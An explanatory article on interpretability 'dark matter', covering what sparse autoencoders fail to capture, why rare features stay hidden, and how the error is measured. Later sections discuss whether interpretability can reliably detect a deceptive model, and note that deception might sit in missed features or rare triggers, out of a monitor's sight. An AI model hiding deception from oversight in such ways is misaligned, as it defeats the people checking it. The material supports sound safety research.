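# Interpretability "dark matter": the computation that feature dictionaries leave unexplained

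## Before July 2024: how feature dictionaries work and how their gaps were measured

In interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, "dark matter" refers to the part of a network that current tools leave unexplained. Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic used the phrase in the company's July 2024 *Circuits Updates* for features too rare for those tools to find. A few months later, Engels, Smith and Tegmark used it in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) for everything a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

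These are different quantities, but both depend on the same tool. Understanding what that tool does and how researchers measured its failures clears up most of the confusion between them.

### Neurons, features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all such models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. At each layer, the network computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. An activation can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers usually collect activations from either the residual stream, which is the running total to which every layer adds its output, or the MLP block, which is the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Each number in the middle of the MLP block is the output of one neuron.

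Reading an activation neuron by neuron often fails because neurons can be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. One neuron in an image model responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

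One explanation is superposition. Suppose a network represents each property of the input it tracks, called a feature, as a direction in activation space. An n-dimensional space has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. Under the superposition hypothesis, networks use this room to store more features than they have neurons. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others seem slightly active too. If features are rare, few of them are active together and there is little interference. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) expresses the idea as a chain of inequalities, with far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible patterns of active features.

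Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated superposition in a small network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour, and the network has to filter that out. The paper showed that superposition occurs in some networks, but Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear what to generalize to real ones.

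Bricken and colleagues tried to train a network without superposition, but its neurons stayed polysemantic even when only one could be active at a time. They explain why with an example of a single on/off neuron and four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the polysemantic neuron. They therefore left the network unchanged and decomposed its activations after training.

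### How a sparse autoencoder works

If an activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list, the task is to recover the list. Mathematicians call this dictionary learning. In general, a few thousand numbers are not enough to determine millions of unknowns, and the problem is solvable only because most of the unknowns are zero for any given token. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an approximate method that takes little compute. It is a second, much simpler network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations.

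The encoder comes first. It multiplies the activation $x$ by a learned matrix and adds a learned offset, which yields one score for each entry in the dictionary. An entry is called a latent, and there are many more latents than dimensions in $x$. Then a sparsity rule sets most of the scores to zero. In Anthropic's early SAEs this is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

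The decoder holds a learned direction $w_i$ for each latent. It adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its strength $z_i$, and the result $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, w_i$$

Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimize, on average over a very large sample of activations,

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i\,\|w_i\|$$

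The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on total latent activity, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy. (Without the factor $\|w_i\|$ the SAE could dodge the penalty by pairing tiny strengths with huge directions.)

The penalty also pulls every strength towards zero, so the SAE systematically underestimates how active its latents should be. This "shrinkage" adds to the reconstruction error even where the dictionary contains exactly the right directions. A TopK SAE avoids shrinkage by dropping the penalty and instead keeping the $k$ highest scores and setting the rest to zero.

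The training objective has no term for meaning, so researchers interpret latents after training. They collect the texts on which a latent is active, and they raise or lower its activation to see how the model's output changes. Anthropic's papers call the latents "features", which is convenient but assumes that each one matches something real in the model.

For example, if an SAE reconstructs the activation (3, 4) as (3, 3), the error is (0, 1). The squared length of the activation is 9 + 16 = 25 and that of the error is 1, so the SAE misses 1/25, or 4%, of the squared length.

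The usual measure, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), does this over many tokens and compares the error with how much the activations vary:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\text{average of } \|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|x-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. An FVU of 0 is a perfect reconstruction, and 1 is no better than guessing the mean every time. The choice of denominator matters. If the mean activation in the example were (3, 2), the token would lie at a squared distance of 4 from it, and the same error would count as 25% instead of 4%.

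The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) has to be read alongside L0, the average number of latents active on a token, because allowing more active latents reduces the error but makes the description of each activation longer. Even a dictionary that scores well on both measures can explain nothing. For example, a dictionary with an entry for every possible activation would reconstruct each one perfectly with a single latent.

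### Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues had studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the network, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on the average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance, so the FVU was at most 0.35.

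The team counted a latent as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. This was true of 2% of the latents in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest therefore had about 12 million live latents, which is why Olah wrote two months later of 13 million features, not 34 million (his figure is evidently a slightly different count of the same dictionary). It had about eight times as many latents as the middle dictionary (34 million against 4 million), but only a little over four times as many live ones. The test probably also counts some working latents as dead, such as one for something that appears once in 100 million tokens.

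To see how complete the dictionaries were, the team picked families of concepts and looked for a latent for each member. They gave the model a prompt naming the concept, took the five most active latents on the last token, had Sonnet write an explanation of each, and asked a person whether any explanation singled out the concept. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. The search would have missed a borough latent that ranked sixth, so the figure may be somewhat low, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

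Whether a concept got a latent depended mostly on how often it occurs in text. Templeton and colleagues tested this on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts of each kind. A dictionary became more likely than not to contain a concept once the concept's frequency reached slightly below one divided by the number of live latents in the dictionary. By this rule, a dictionary would need on the order of a billion live latents to be likely to contain a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

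However, a dictionary that lacks a latent for a concept may still capture the information through other latents. In the paper's example, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. Larger dictionaries also use some of their extra latents to make finer distinctions. The smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. Other latents in the larger dictionaries, such as a group for earthquakes, had no counterpart in the smallest. Counting latents therefore gives a poor estimate of how many features a model has.

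The team had no such estimate, and doubted that "all the features" was the right way to think about the problem. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding them all. They wrote that finding every feature in every layer with the methods of the time would take much more compute than training the model. They called this untenable and asked for SAEs that needed less compute, or that could learn a rare feature from fewer examples.

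*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online reply, raises a related worry. Anthropic had measured how likely a concept is to be present when its latent is active. It also matters for safety work how likely an important feature is to have a latent at all, and even a striking collection of good latents is no evidence about that.

### An error that larger dictionaries do not remove

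*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024), published by OpenAI in June 2024, examined whether larger dictionaries could close the gaps. Its largest TopK SAE had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. Better starting values and an extra loss term kept dead latents down to 7%, so the waste from dead latents in Anthropic's largest dictionary was fixable.

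Their other finding was less encouraging. They trained SAEs with different numbers of latents $n$ and active latents $k$, and fitted a formula to the resulting error, scaled in the same way as FVU:

$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \log k + \beta_n \log n + \gamma \log k \log n} + e^{\zeta + \eta \log k}$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second does not depend on $n$. With the fitted values $\zeta = -1.32$ and $\eta = -0.085$, the second term is about 0.20 with 32 active latents and 0.18 with 128. For 32 active latents, the formula gives a total error of 0.53 with ten thousand latents and 0.43 with a hundred thousand, and the error never goes below 0.20 however many latents are added.

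Gao and colleagues had not expected a nonzero constant, since in principle a large enough dictionary can reconstruct anything, but the formula fitted substantially worse without it. They guessed that activations mix parts with more and less structure, and that some part may be plain noise. To see how noise would behave, they trained SAEs on random numbers. The error fell with dictionary size raised to the power −0.04, against roughly −0.26 for real activations from GPT-2 small, an older and much smaller model. Error that falls this slowly looks constant over any range of dictionary sizes that is practical to test. The 0.20 is therefore an extrapolation, and it may reflect error that shrinks extremely slowly rather than a true floor.

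The difference hardly matters to anyone hoping to get a complete account by building bigger dictionaries. Engels and colleagues started from the constant term when they began to split the error into parts. Gao and colleagues also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

### What the error costs the model

Squared error treats all directions equally, but the model may depend heavily on some and hardly at all on others. A more direct test is to replace the original activation with the reconstruction, run the rest of the model, and measure how much the loss (the model's error in predicting the next token) increases.

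Papers often reported the result as "loss recovered":

$$1 - \frac{\text{loss with SAE} - \text{original loss}}{\text{loss with activation set to zero} - \text{original loss}}$$

Loss recovered compares the SAE with setting the whole residual stream to zero, which damages the model so badly that almost any SAE looks good by comparison. Suppose the original loss is 2, the loss with the SAE is 2.5 and the loss with zeros is 12. Loss recovered is then (12 − 2.5) / (12 − 2) = 95%, although a rise from 2 to 2.5 makes a language model much worse.

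Gao and colleagues proposed a different measure, the amount of training compute needed to produce a model that predicts text only as well as the original model does with the SAE inserted. With their 16-million-latent SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same drop in performance corresponds to a loss recovered of 98.2%.

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, thought in 2024 that many people outside the field had not noticed this. He estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs at one layer usually reduces a model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. OpenAI's 10% was the best result he knew of. Tracing a computation through several layers requires several SAEs, which could reduce performance further. He objected to the loss recovered metric partly because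 of its zero baseline and partly because of its linear scale. The lower the loss already is, the more compute each further improvement takes, so a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is equivalent to losing much more compute than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, yet both count equally on a linear scale.

His range is rough because he extrapolated it from published curves that relate compute to loss, and he found most papers' scores hard to convert. The measure is also awkward to use, since it requires knowing how smaller versions of the same model perform. It doesn't directly show how many features are missing. A dictionary with only half of a model's features, or a tenth of them, might raise the loss by just a fraction of a unit, because common features account for most of the model's ability to predict ordinary text. An SAE that seriously degrades a model when inserted can still be useful for finding out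 what the model represents.

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) still uses the GPT-4 figure of 10% to illustrate how inserting a dictionary harms a language model's performance. The paper tries to reduce this harm by adjusting the model to fit its SAE.

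## July 2024: Olah's argument that rare features stay hidden, and what it warns against

By mid-2024, Anthropic's researchers knew that their dictionaries were incomplete and that rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. In "The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?", a few paragraphs in Anthropic's July update, Olah tried to estimate how much was missing and suggested that most of it might stay out of reach. The team asked readers to treat the update like preliminary thoughts from a colleague at a lab meeting.

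### The argument from San Francisco

Olah began with the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, whose 13 million features included some for San Francisco neighbourhoods. Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah presumed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks. If each has its own feature, the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary contains. That would be at least 1.3 billion (the note gives only the ratio), and the missing features would be correspondingly rarer in text.

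The ratio comes from one city, and chemistry or grammar may not have the same long tail. Olah also had other hints that rare features were missing. Claude had learned who Chris Olah was, but the team was a long way from finding a Chris Olah feature. There might also be "memorization features". In their one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues had found chains of features in which each feature makes a token likely, and that token activates the next feature. If a large model uses such chains to recite particular passages, it could need a great many features that are almost never active.

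Olah concluded that the vast majority of features could be very rare, and that without a significant breakthrough it may be effectively impossible to find features below some frequency. The note compares dictionary learning to a telescope that at first showed only the brightest stars, which stand for the most common and important features. Better methods reveal fainter ones, but a large part of the network may remain unobservable.

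In a footnote, Olah explained that he meant "dark matter" in its original, broader sense of any matter that astronomers could not observe directly but whose influence they could see. Astronomers only later came to agree that it is probably a different kind of matter from ordinary matter. Olah chose the earlier sense because interpretability is closer to the cosmology of the early 20th century than to that of the 21st. The hidden features may therefore be ordinary features that happen to be rare, and their visible influence is presumably Claude's ability to answer questions about coffee shops. Olah liked the analogy partly because it suggests studying such features indirectly.

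Olah qualified this conclusion by describing rare features as less important, because they seldom come up. Whether the rarest features really are out of reach also depends on whether some variant of dictionary learning could be orders of magnitude more efficient. Olah called this a critical open question and considered such a variant "very uncertain" but not totally impossible.

In the same update, Olah listed missing features as one of five obstacles in a note called "The Next Five Hurdles". The other four were cross-layer superposition (features spread over several layers), attention superposition (a similar overlap among attention heads, which move information between tokens), interference weights (connections between features that exist only because of superposition) and zooming out (using many small parts to understand the whole). A year earlier, Olah would have named superposition as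 the most important problem. The new list reflected the progress made with dictionaries, and Olah was optimistic that researchers could work on all five hurdles in parallel.

### Why rarity hides a feature

A model can have many features that almost never appear in an SAE's training data. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has 1.3 billion rare features, each active on one token in a billion, and a researcher trains an SAE on 10 billion tokens. Each feature then appears about ten times on average during training. If the features appear independently, about 59,000 of them never appear. Ten examples are very few to learn from, since training mostly adjusts a latent on the tokens where it is active.

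Learning such a feature also barely lowers the SAE's error. Suppose a latent for it would remove a squared error of 1 from every token on which the feature is active. That lowers the average error by 0.001 if the feature is active on one token in a thousand, but by only 0.000000001 if it is active on one in a billion. The reduction is a million times larger for the common feature, so while latents are scarce, training uses them for common features. Splitting a common feature more finely, as with the eleven latents for San Francisco, may even lower the error more than learning a rare one.

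Dictionaries miss rare features because they have too few latents and are trained on too few examples of those features. The sparsity penalty is not the cause, because a latent incurs it only when active, so for a rare feature the penalty shrinks in the same proportion as the benefit. Both shortages are hard to fix. If the model's activations have 4,096 numbers each, a dictionary with 1.3 billion latents needs about 11 trillion parameters for its encoder and decoder, and it covers only one layer. Training it on a thousand examples of each feature would take a trillion tokens.

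With the same numbers, however, an average of 1.3 rare features in total are active on each token, and about 73% of tokens have at least one. Most tokens therefore involve a feature that the dictionary lacks, but that feature differs from token to token.

This doesn't mean that rare features make up most of the reconstruction error. Anthropic's dictionaries had up to 300 latents active on an average token, and the missing 1.3 is about 0.4% of that. If rare features are about as strong as common ones, they would explain only a small part of the variance those dictionaries missed. Features of intermediate rarity would add to the total, and a real model surely has many of them. Even so, a dictionary could lack 99% of a model's features, which are dark matter in Olah's sense, and still have a small reconstruction error, which is dark matter in the later sense.

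### Does every fact need its own feature?

Olah made the estimate by counting things that Claude knows and assuming that each has a feature. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, challenged that assumption in a personal essay in August 2024, *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024). Smith considered the weak claim, that networks represent many things as directions in activation space, well supported. The strong claim is that networks represent everything this way. If that is true, and each direction also has a single meaning that people can understand, then a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model. Smith thought that researchers often relied on this picture without defending it, and cited a July 2024 illustration by Olah and colleagues as an example.

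Without the strong claim, Claude's ability to recall a coffee shop doesn't imply that it has a coffee-shop feature. Smith gives the example of a model that represents three shapes in three colours. The model needs only six features, because it can combine a colour feature with a shape feature. But an SAE with enough latents may learn a separate latent for each of the nine combinations, such as "red circle".

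Olah's own example of street intersections shows how quickly the gap widens with larger numbers. Suppose 100 streets run north to south and 100 run east to west, and each street in one group crosses every street in the other. A model can then represent all 10,000 intersections with 200 street features by activating two at a time, so counting one feature per intersection gives a total 50 times too high.

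A coffee shop is a harder case, because nothing in its name implies its address. The model has to store the address somewhere, but it might do so in its weights without setting aside a direction for the shop. Smith draws here on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can have knowledge tacitly, without representing it explicitly in any one part. For example, a network may move knights correctly in chess because many circuits and rules of thumb together produce legal moves, without looking up a rule for how knights move. Dennett reasoned that if the network did look up a rule, another process would have to apply it, and eventually some process must work without looking up a rule.

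Olah's hundredfold ratio is therefore not a safe lower bound. If Claude combines common features to identify a place, the dictionary may already contain the pieces, as with the two latents that together pick out New York City. But if the knowledge is tacit, no dictionary of directions will ever list it, so Smith's objection may leave even more of the model unexplained, although it lowers the estimate of missing features.

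The number of features also depends on what counts as one feature. In another note in the July update, Olah discussed features that take up more than one dimension. For example, a model might place "midnight on Tuesday" between its representations of Tuesday and Wednesday, which would be some evidence that it represents time in the week continuously. Each point along such a continuum has its own direction, and Olah observed that treating every one as a feature would give an infinite set. An estimate of 1.3 billion is better read as a rough indication of how many things a model can distinguish than as a count of separate objects to be found.

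In a later review of the essay, Smith regretted not having been more confident, and wrote that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title. Smith now thought one objection was probably always fatal to versions of the hypothesis in which every feature has a clear meaning. The objection is that saying a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it leaves unexplained how the feature "understands" the concept. For instance, a feature labeled "Arabic" might respond only to the alphabet or also to grammar, and the label doesn't show which. Smith still thought SAEs were useful approximations for exploring and debugging a model, but not a way to find its true variables.

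### What a dictionary can and cannot show

Missing features only slightly weaken claims that something is present. Suppose a latent is active on texts about deception, and increasing its activation makes a model more deceptive. This is evidence that the model represents something related to deception and that the representation affects its behaviour, however many other features are missing from the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues reported findings of this kind for deception, power-seeking and bias in Claude 3 Sonnet.

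A claim of absence is much harder to support. "Nothing in this model represents a plan to deceive its users" is a claim about every feature in the model, so a single feature missing from the dictionary can make it false. Olah's argument is a reason not to draw that conclusion when a search of the dictionary finds nothing harmful, because the search covers only the features the dictionary contains.

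Researchers had seriously hoped to be able to say that a model lacks certain features. In a 2022 paper on superposition, Elhage and colleagues, including Olah, called listing every feature in a model the most promising way to show that it won't do certain harmful things. A full list was also supposed to reveal "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody had thought to test for. Some researchers call this strategy enumerative safety. If each neuron stood for one feature, researchers could make the list by going through the neurons one by one, but superposition prevents this. If a model has 1.3 billion features and the dictionary has 13 million, inspecting every entry checks 1% of the model's features.

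Even when a concept has a latent, the latent's inactivity is only weak evidence that the model isn't using the concept. In the July update, Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson of Anthropic tried to measure how often four well-known latents are active when their concepts are present. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets of text, each 128 tokens long, for their relevance to each concept, and then checked whether the latent was active on the relevant ones. The snippets mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge too rarely to give a result for that latent. The team's loose labels for the other three didn't fully describe when they were active, and there was some evidence that several latents each cover part of a broad topic.

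Olah's point that rare features matter less is true of how well a model predicts ordinary text, but it is less reassuring about safety, because a model might misbehave only in response to an unusual trigger. In a service that processes a trillion tokens a day (again an illustrative figure), a feature active on one token in a billion would be active a thousand times a day. A dictionary trained on ordinary text would also be likely to miss such a feature.

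### Amodei and Nanda on partial understanding

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, brought the gap between features found and features estimated to a wider audience in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model may have a billion or more concepts. Taken at face value, these figures mean the company had found at most about 3%. The true share is probably closer to 1%, since most latents in the largest dictionary were dead. Amodei presents the billion figure as Anthropic's belief and doesn't derive it, so it shouldn't count as independent support for Olah's estimate.

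Amodei was nevertheless optimistic. The long-run aim was a kind of brain scan with a high probability of detecting a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Anthropic's goal was that interpretability could "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This is a weaker goal than enumerative safety, which would have to catch every problem. Amodei also wrote that partial progress is useful, since each advance makes problems easier to diagnose. As an example, the essay describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. However, these teams knew there was a flaw to find, while a team examining a new model doesn't know whether there is one and has to decide when to stop looking.

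That May, Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, published a more pessimistic essay in a personal capacity, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025). Nanda argued that neither interpretability nor tests of a model's behaviour were on course to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligent systems, and suggested a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe as a rough standard of high reliability.

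Several of the reasons concern dark matter. SAEs have errors and often miss things, and models seem to contain a long tail of odd heuristics and special cases alongside their clean structure. Nanda guessed that important capabilities such as deception are part of the clean structure, but couldn't be sure. To show that a model has no circuit for deception, researchers would need to know how much of the model they must understand, and Nanda asked whether 90%, 99% or 99.99% would be enough. Nanda was more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, but thought that failing to show this "tells us little".

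The two essays disagree less than their titles suggest. Nanda first responded to the claim that interpretability is the *only* reliable way to detect deception, then edited the post after noticing that Amodei hadn't quite said that. Nanda was also unsure how far the pessimism would hold if many AI systems took over the research, since they could, for example, inspect every latent in detail. That would make a dictionary easier to check, but it wouldn't help with features the dictionary lacks.

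One commenter on Nanda's post suggested that researchers may not need to understand a model completely. If they understand 99.9% of it, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception hidden there. Another commenter agreed in principle but knew of no explanation that accounted for more than about 20–50% of what it was meant to explain, even for tiny parts of a model. Nanda added that an SAE's reconstruction can carry information that its latents' labels don't capture, for instance in the latents' exact strengths, so researchers who run only the reconstruction may still not understand everything in it. Running only the reconstruction also makes the model much worse at predicting text, as OpenAI found with GPT-4.

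Safety tests can be useful without being complete, which is a better answer to the problem of missing features. Nanda recommended using interpretability as one layer among several, and stressed that it adds value if its mistakes differ from those of other methods. Suppose that tests of a model's behaviour miss 10% of deceptive models and an examination of its internals misses half. Passing the examination wouldn't prove that a model is safe, but if the two methods fail independently, together they miss only 5%. If the examination misses every deceptive model that the behavioural tests miss, it adds nothing.

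Another commenter on Nanda's post argued that researchers can measure whether deception in successive models is high and rising, or low and falling, without listing every feature. The commenter admitted that this rests on further assumptions. For example, the measured part of each model has to represent the unmeasured part fairly. A trend in the visible features could mislead if the deception moved into features that the tools miss.

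Researchers can also use probes instead of dictionaries to look for dangers they can name in advance. A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled activations to detect one chosen property, such as deception. Researchers can collect examples of a property that is rare in ordinary text, so they can train a probe for it even if an SAE hasn't found it. In a July 2025 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Nanda said that probes are cheap enough to use as monitors, whereas a method that doubled the cost of running Google's Gemini would double the budget needed to run it. An alarm from a probe doesn't prove that a model is misaligned, and people still have to work out what went wrong. In the comments on his post, Nanda said he would be shocked if probes could exceed 99% confidence on new generations of models in unfamiliar situations. Because someone has to choose what each probe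 looks for, probes cannot replace a complete list of features for finding dangers that nobody has thought of.

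## October 2024 to early 2026: what the unexplained part consists of

Researchers could not directly examine the features that Olah called dark matter, because nobody had found them. Reconstruction error is easier to study, because anyone with an SAE can compute it for a token by subtracting the SAE's reconstruction from the original activation. In an October 2024 preprint, published the following April, Engels and colleagues called this error "dark matter". They wanted to know what it contains and why some of it seems to remain however large the dictionary is, as Gao and colleagues had found.

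### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues asked how much of the error a very simple formula could predict. They looked for the matrix $B$ that, when multiplied by the activation $x$, comes closest on average to the error. They called the part it predicts linear error and the rest nonlinear error:

$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(x - \hat{x} - Bx)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

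A missing feature should mostly produce linear error. Suppose an activation has three numbers, each the strength of one feature, and an SAE has learned only the first two features. For the activation (3, 4, 2) the error is (0, 0, 2), and for (1, 0, 5) it is (0, 0, 5). A matrix that keeps the third number and sets the other two to zero predicts the error perfectly on every token.

Now suppose the SAE has learned all three features but ignores any strength below 1. A feature with strength 0 gives an error of 0, strength 0.5 gives an error of 0.5, and strength 3 gives an error of 0. No straight line passes through all three points, so a linear formula cannot predict this error. An SAE's errors on features it has learned therefore tend to be nonlinear.

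The team tested 329 SAEs that other groups had trained on Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1, which are both openly available. They took about 247,000 activations from 300 passages of text, fitted the formulas on 150,000 of them, and measured the formulas' accuracy on the remaining 97,000.

The matrix predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. A similar formula for the size of the error generally predicted 70% to 95% of the variance, though it did worse in the first and last few layers. Shrinkage was not the main reason the matrix could predict the error. If the matrix were only lengthening reconstructions that were too short, its predictions would point in almost the same direction as the activations, but the cosine similarity between them (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) was only about 0.5.

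In the middle layers, wider dictionaries with the same L0 had less linear error but about the same amount of nonlinear error. If this trend continues, adding latents will not remove the nonlinear error. When Engels and colleagues extrapolated the total error, it levelled off above the nonlinear error, which implies that some linear error would also remain. They divided the error into absent features, linear error that persists at any width, and nonlinear error. Only the absent features resemble dark matter in Olah's sense.

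The trend is less clear in the earlier and later layers tested, where nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionaries widened, although few SAEs were available for comparison.

### What the nonlinear part might be

To test whether the two parts differ, the team trained a new SAE on each. Both parts came from a single SAE with about 16,000 latents, whose linear and nonlinear errors were roughly equal in size. The new SAE trained on nonlinear error had an FVU of about 0.59, compared with 0.54 for the one trained on linear error. Its latents also scored about five percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. Both differences are consistent with nonlinear error containing fewer unlearned features, but they are small. An SAE can reconstruct some of the variance even in random numbers, so neither FVU measures how many real features a part contains.

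Nonlinear error affects the model's loss. When the researchers added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the loss fell roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

They tried two ways of reducing the nonlinear error. The first kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best latents and strengths on each token. This lowered the total FVU by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. The second predicted the error from the outputs of SAEs on earlier parts of the network. Those outputs predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and at most about 10% of the total error, so most of both remained unexplained.

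Engels and colleagues suggested that nonlinear error comes mostly from the SAE itself, because the directions and strengths it learns are slightly wrong. The hypothesis depends on a model of activations as a sum of sparse features and a "dense" remainder, which might be noise or something that single directions cannot represent. The split is clean only if the missing features and the remainder are orthogonal to the features the SAE has learned.

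They tested the method on artificial activations. When they built these from a real SAE's latents and added known amounts of two kinds of noise, their estimates correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90. When they used 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions instead, the method failed even without added noise. This failure shows that the method depends on how the features are arranged, though the team pointed out that random directions may be a poor substitute for real features.

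This is a serious limitation for anyone looking for Olah's rare features. Under the superposition hypothesis, a model has far more features than dimensions, so most missing features must overlap with learned ones. A matrix cannot separate them completely, so part of their contribution will end up in the nonlinear error. The experiments therefore don't show that nonlinear error contains no missing features.

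They also do not show that the features behind the linear error are rare. In a discussion of the online post *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, the commenter Clément suggested that this error may come from weak features that each take up several dimensions. An SAE would need several latents to represent each such feature and would gain little accuracy, so it might leave these features out even if they were common.

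### Low error without the right features

A dictionary can also reconstruct activations well with the wrong directions. This is hard to detect in a real model because nobody knows its true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, each with the correct number of latents and the correct L0.

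When all features were equally common, three of the four kinds of SAE explained about 67% of the variance. One of these was BatchTopK, which picks the most active latents across a whole batch of tokens. It found only 3 of the 3,200 features, counting a feature as found if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. But a TopK SAE, which picks latents separately for each token, found 99.9% of the features.

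The team then varied the features' frequencies, from about one token in 16 to one in 300,000. All four kinds of dictionary now explained about 71% of the variance, but each missed more than half of the features. TopK found 43% of them and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all among the most common. This is consistent with Olah's earlier argument that rare features would be the ones to stay hidden.

The test is harder than real activations in one way, because the number of active features is a fifth of the number of dimensions. In the team's main experiments on real activations, the ratio was 7% (160 active latents in 2,304 dimensions). The test is easier in another way, because the artificial features occur independently of one another.

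For real models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which they had fixed some parts at random values. A "frozen decoder" has random directions that never change, while a "frozen encoder" has random weights that determine when each latent is active. In a "soft-frozen decoder", each direction can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of the smallest Gemma 2 model:

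| SAE | Variance explained | Concept detection | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Concept detection measures how accurately the single best latent identifies something such as a person's profession. Guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing measures whether changing the latents can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others. On an automated test of interpretability, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

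According to the paper's abstract, the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, but this claim relies on the best baseline for each test. The frozen decoder comes close on concept detection and does badly on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. Across three layers in two models, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at concept detection in 21 of the 30 and at editing in 20.

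The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point has turned by 37 degrees, enough to have a similarity of 0.6 with a learned direction, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Requiring a similarity of 0.95 to the starting point, which leaves much less room for learning, lowered the editing score only to 0.68 and the concept detection score to 0.64.

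Even with these reservations, the gaps are small enough that a good score on these tests is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) had reached a similar conclusion by randomizing the language model instead of the SAE. In many settings, SAEs trained on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing from text, got scores similar to those of SAEs trained on trained models.

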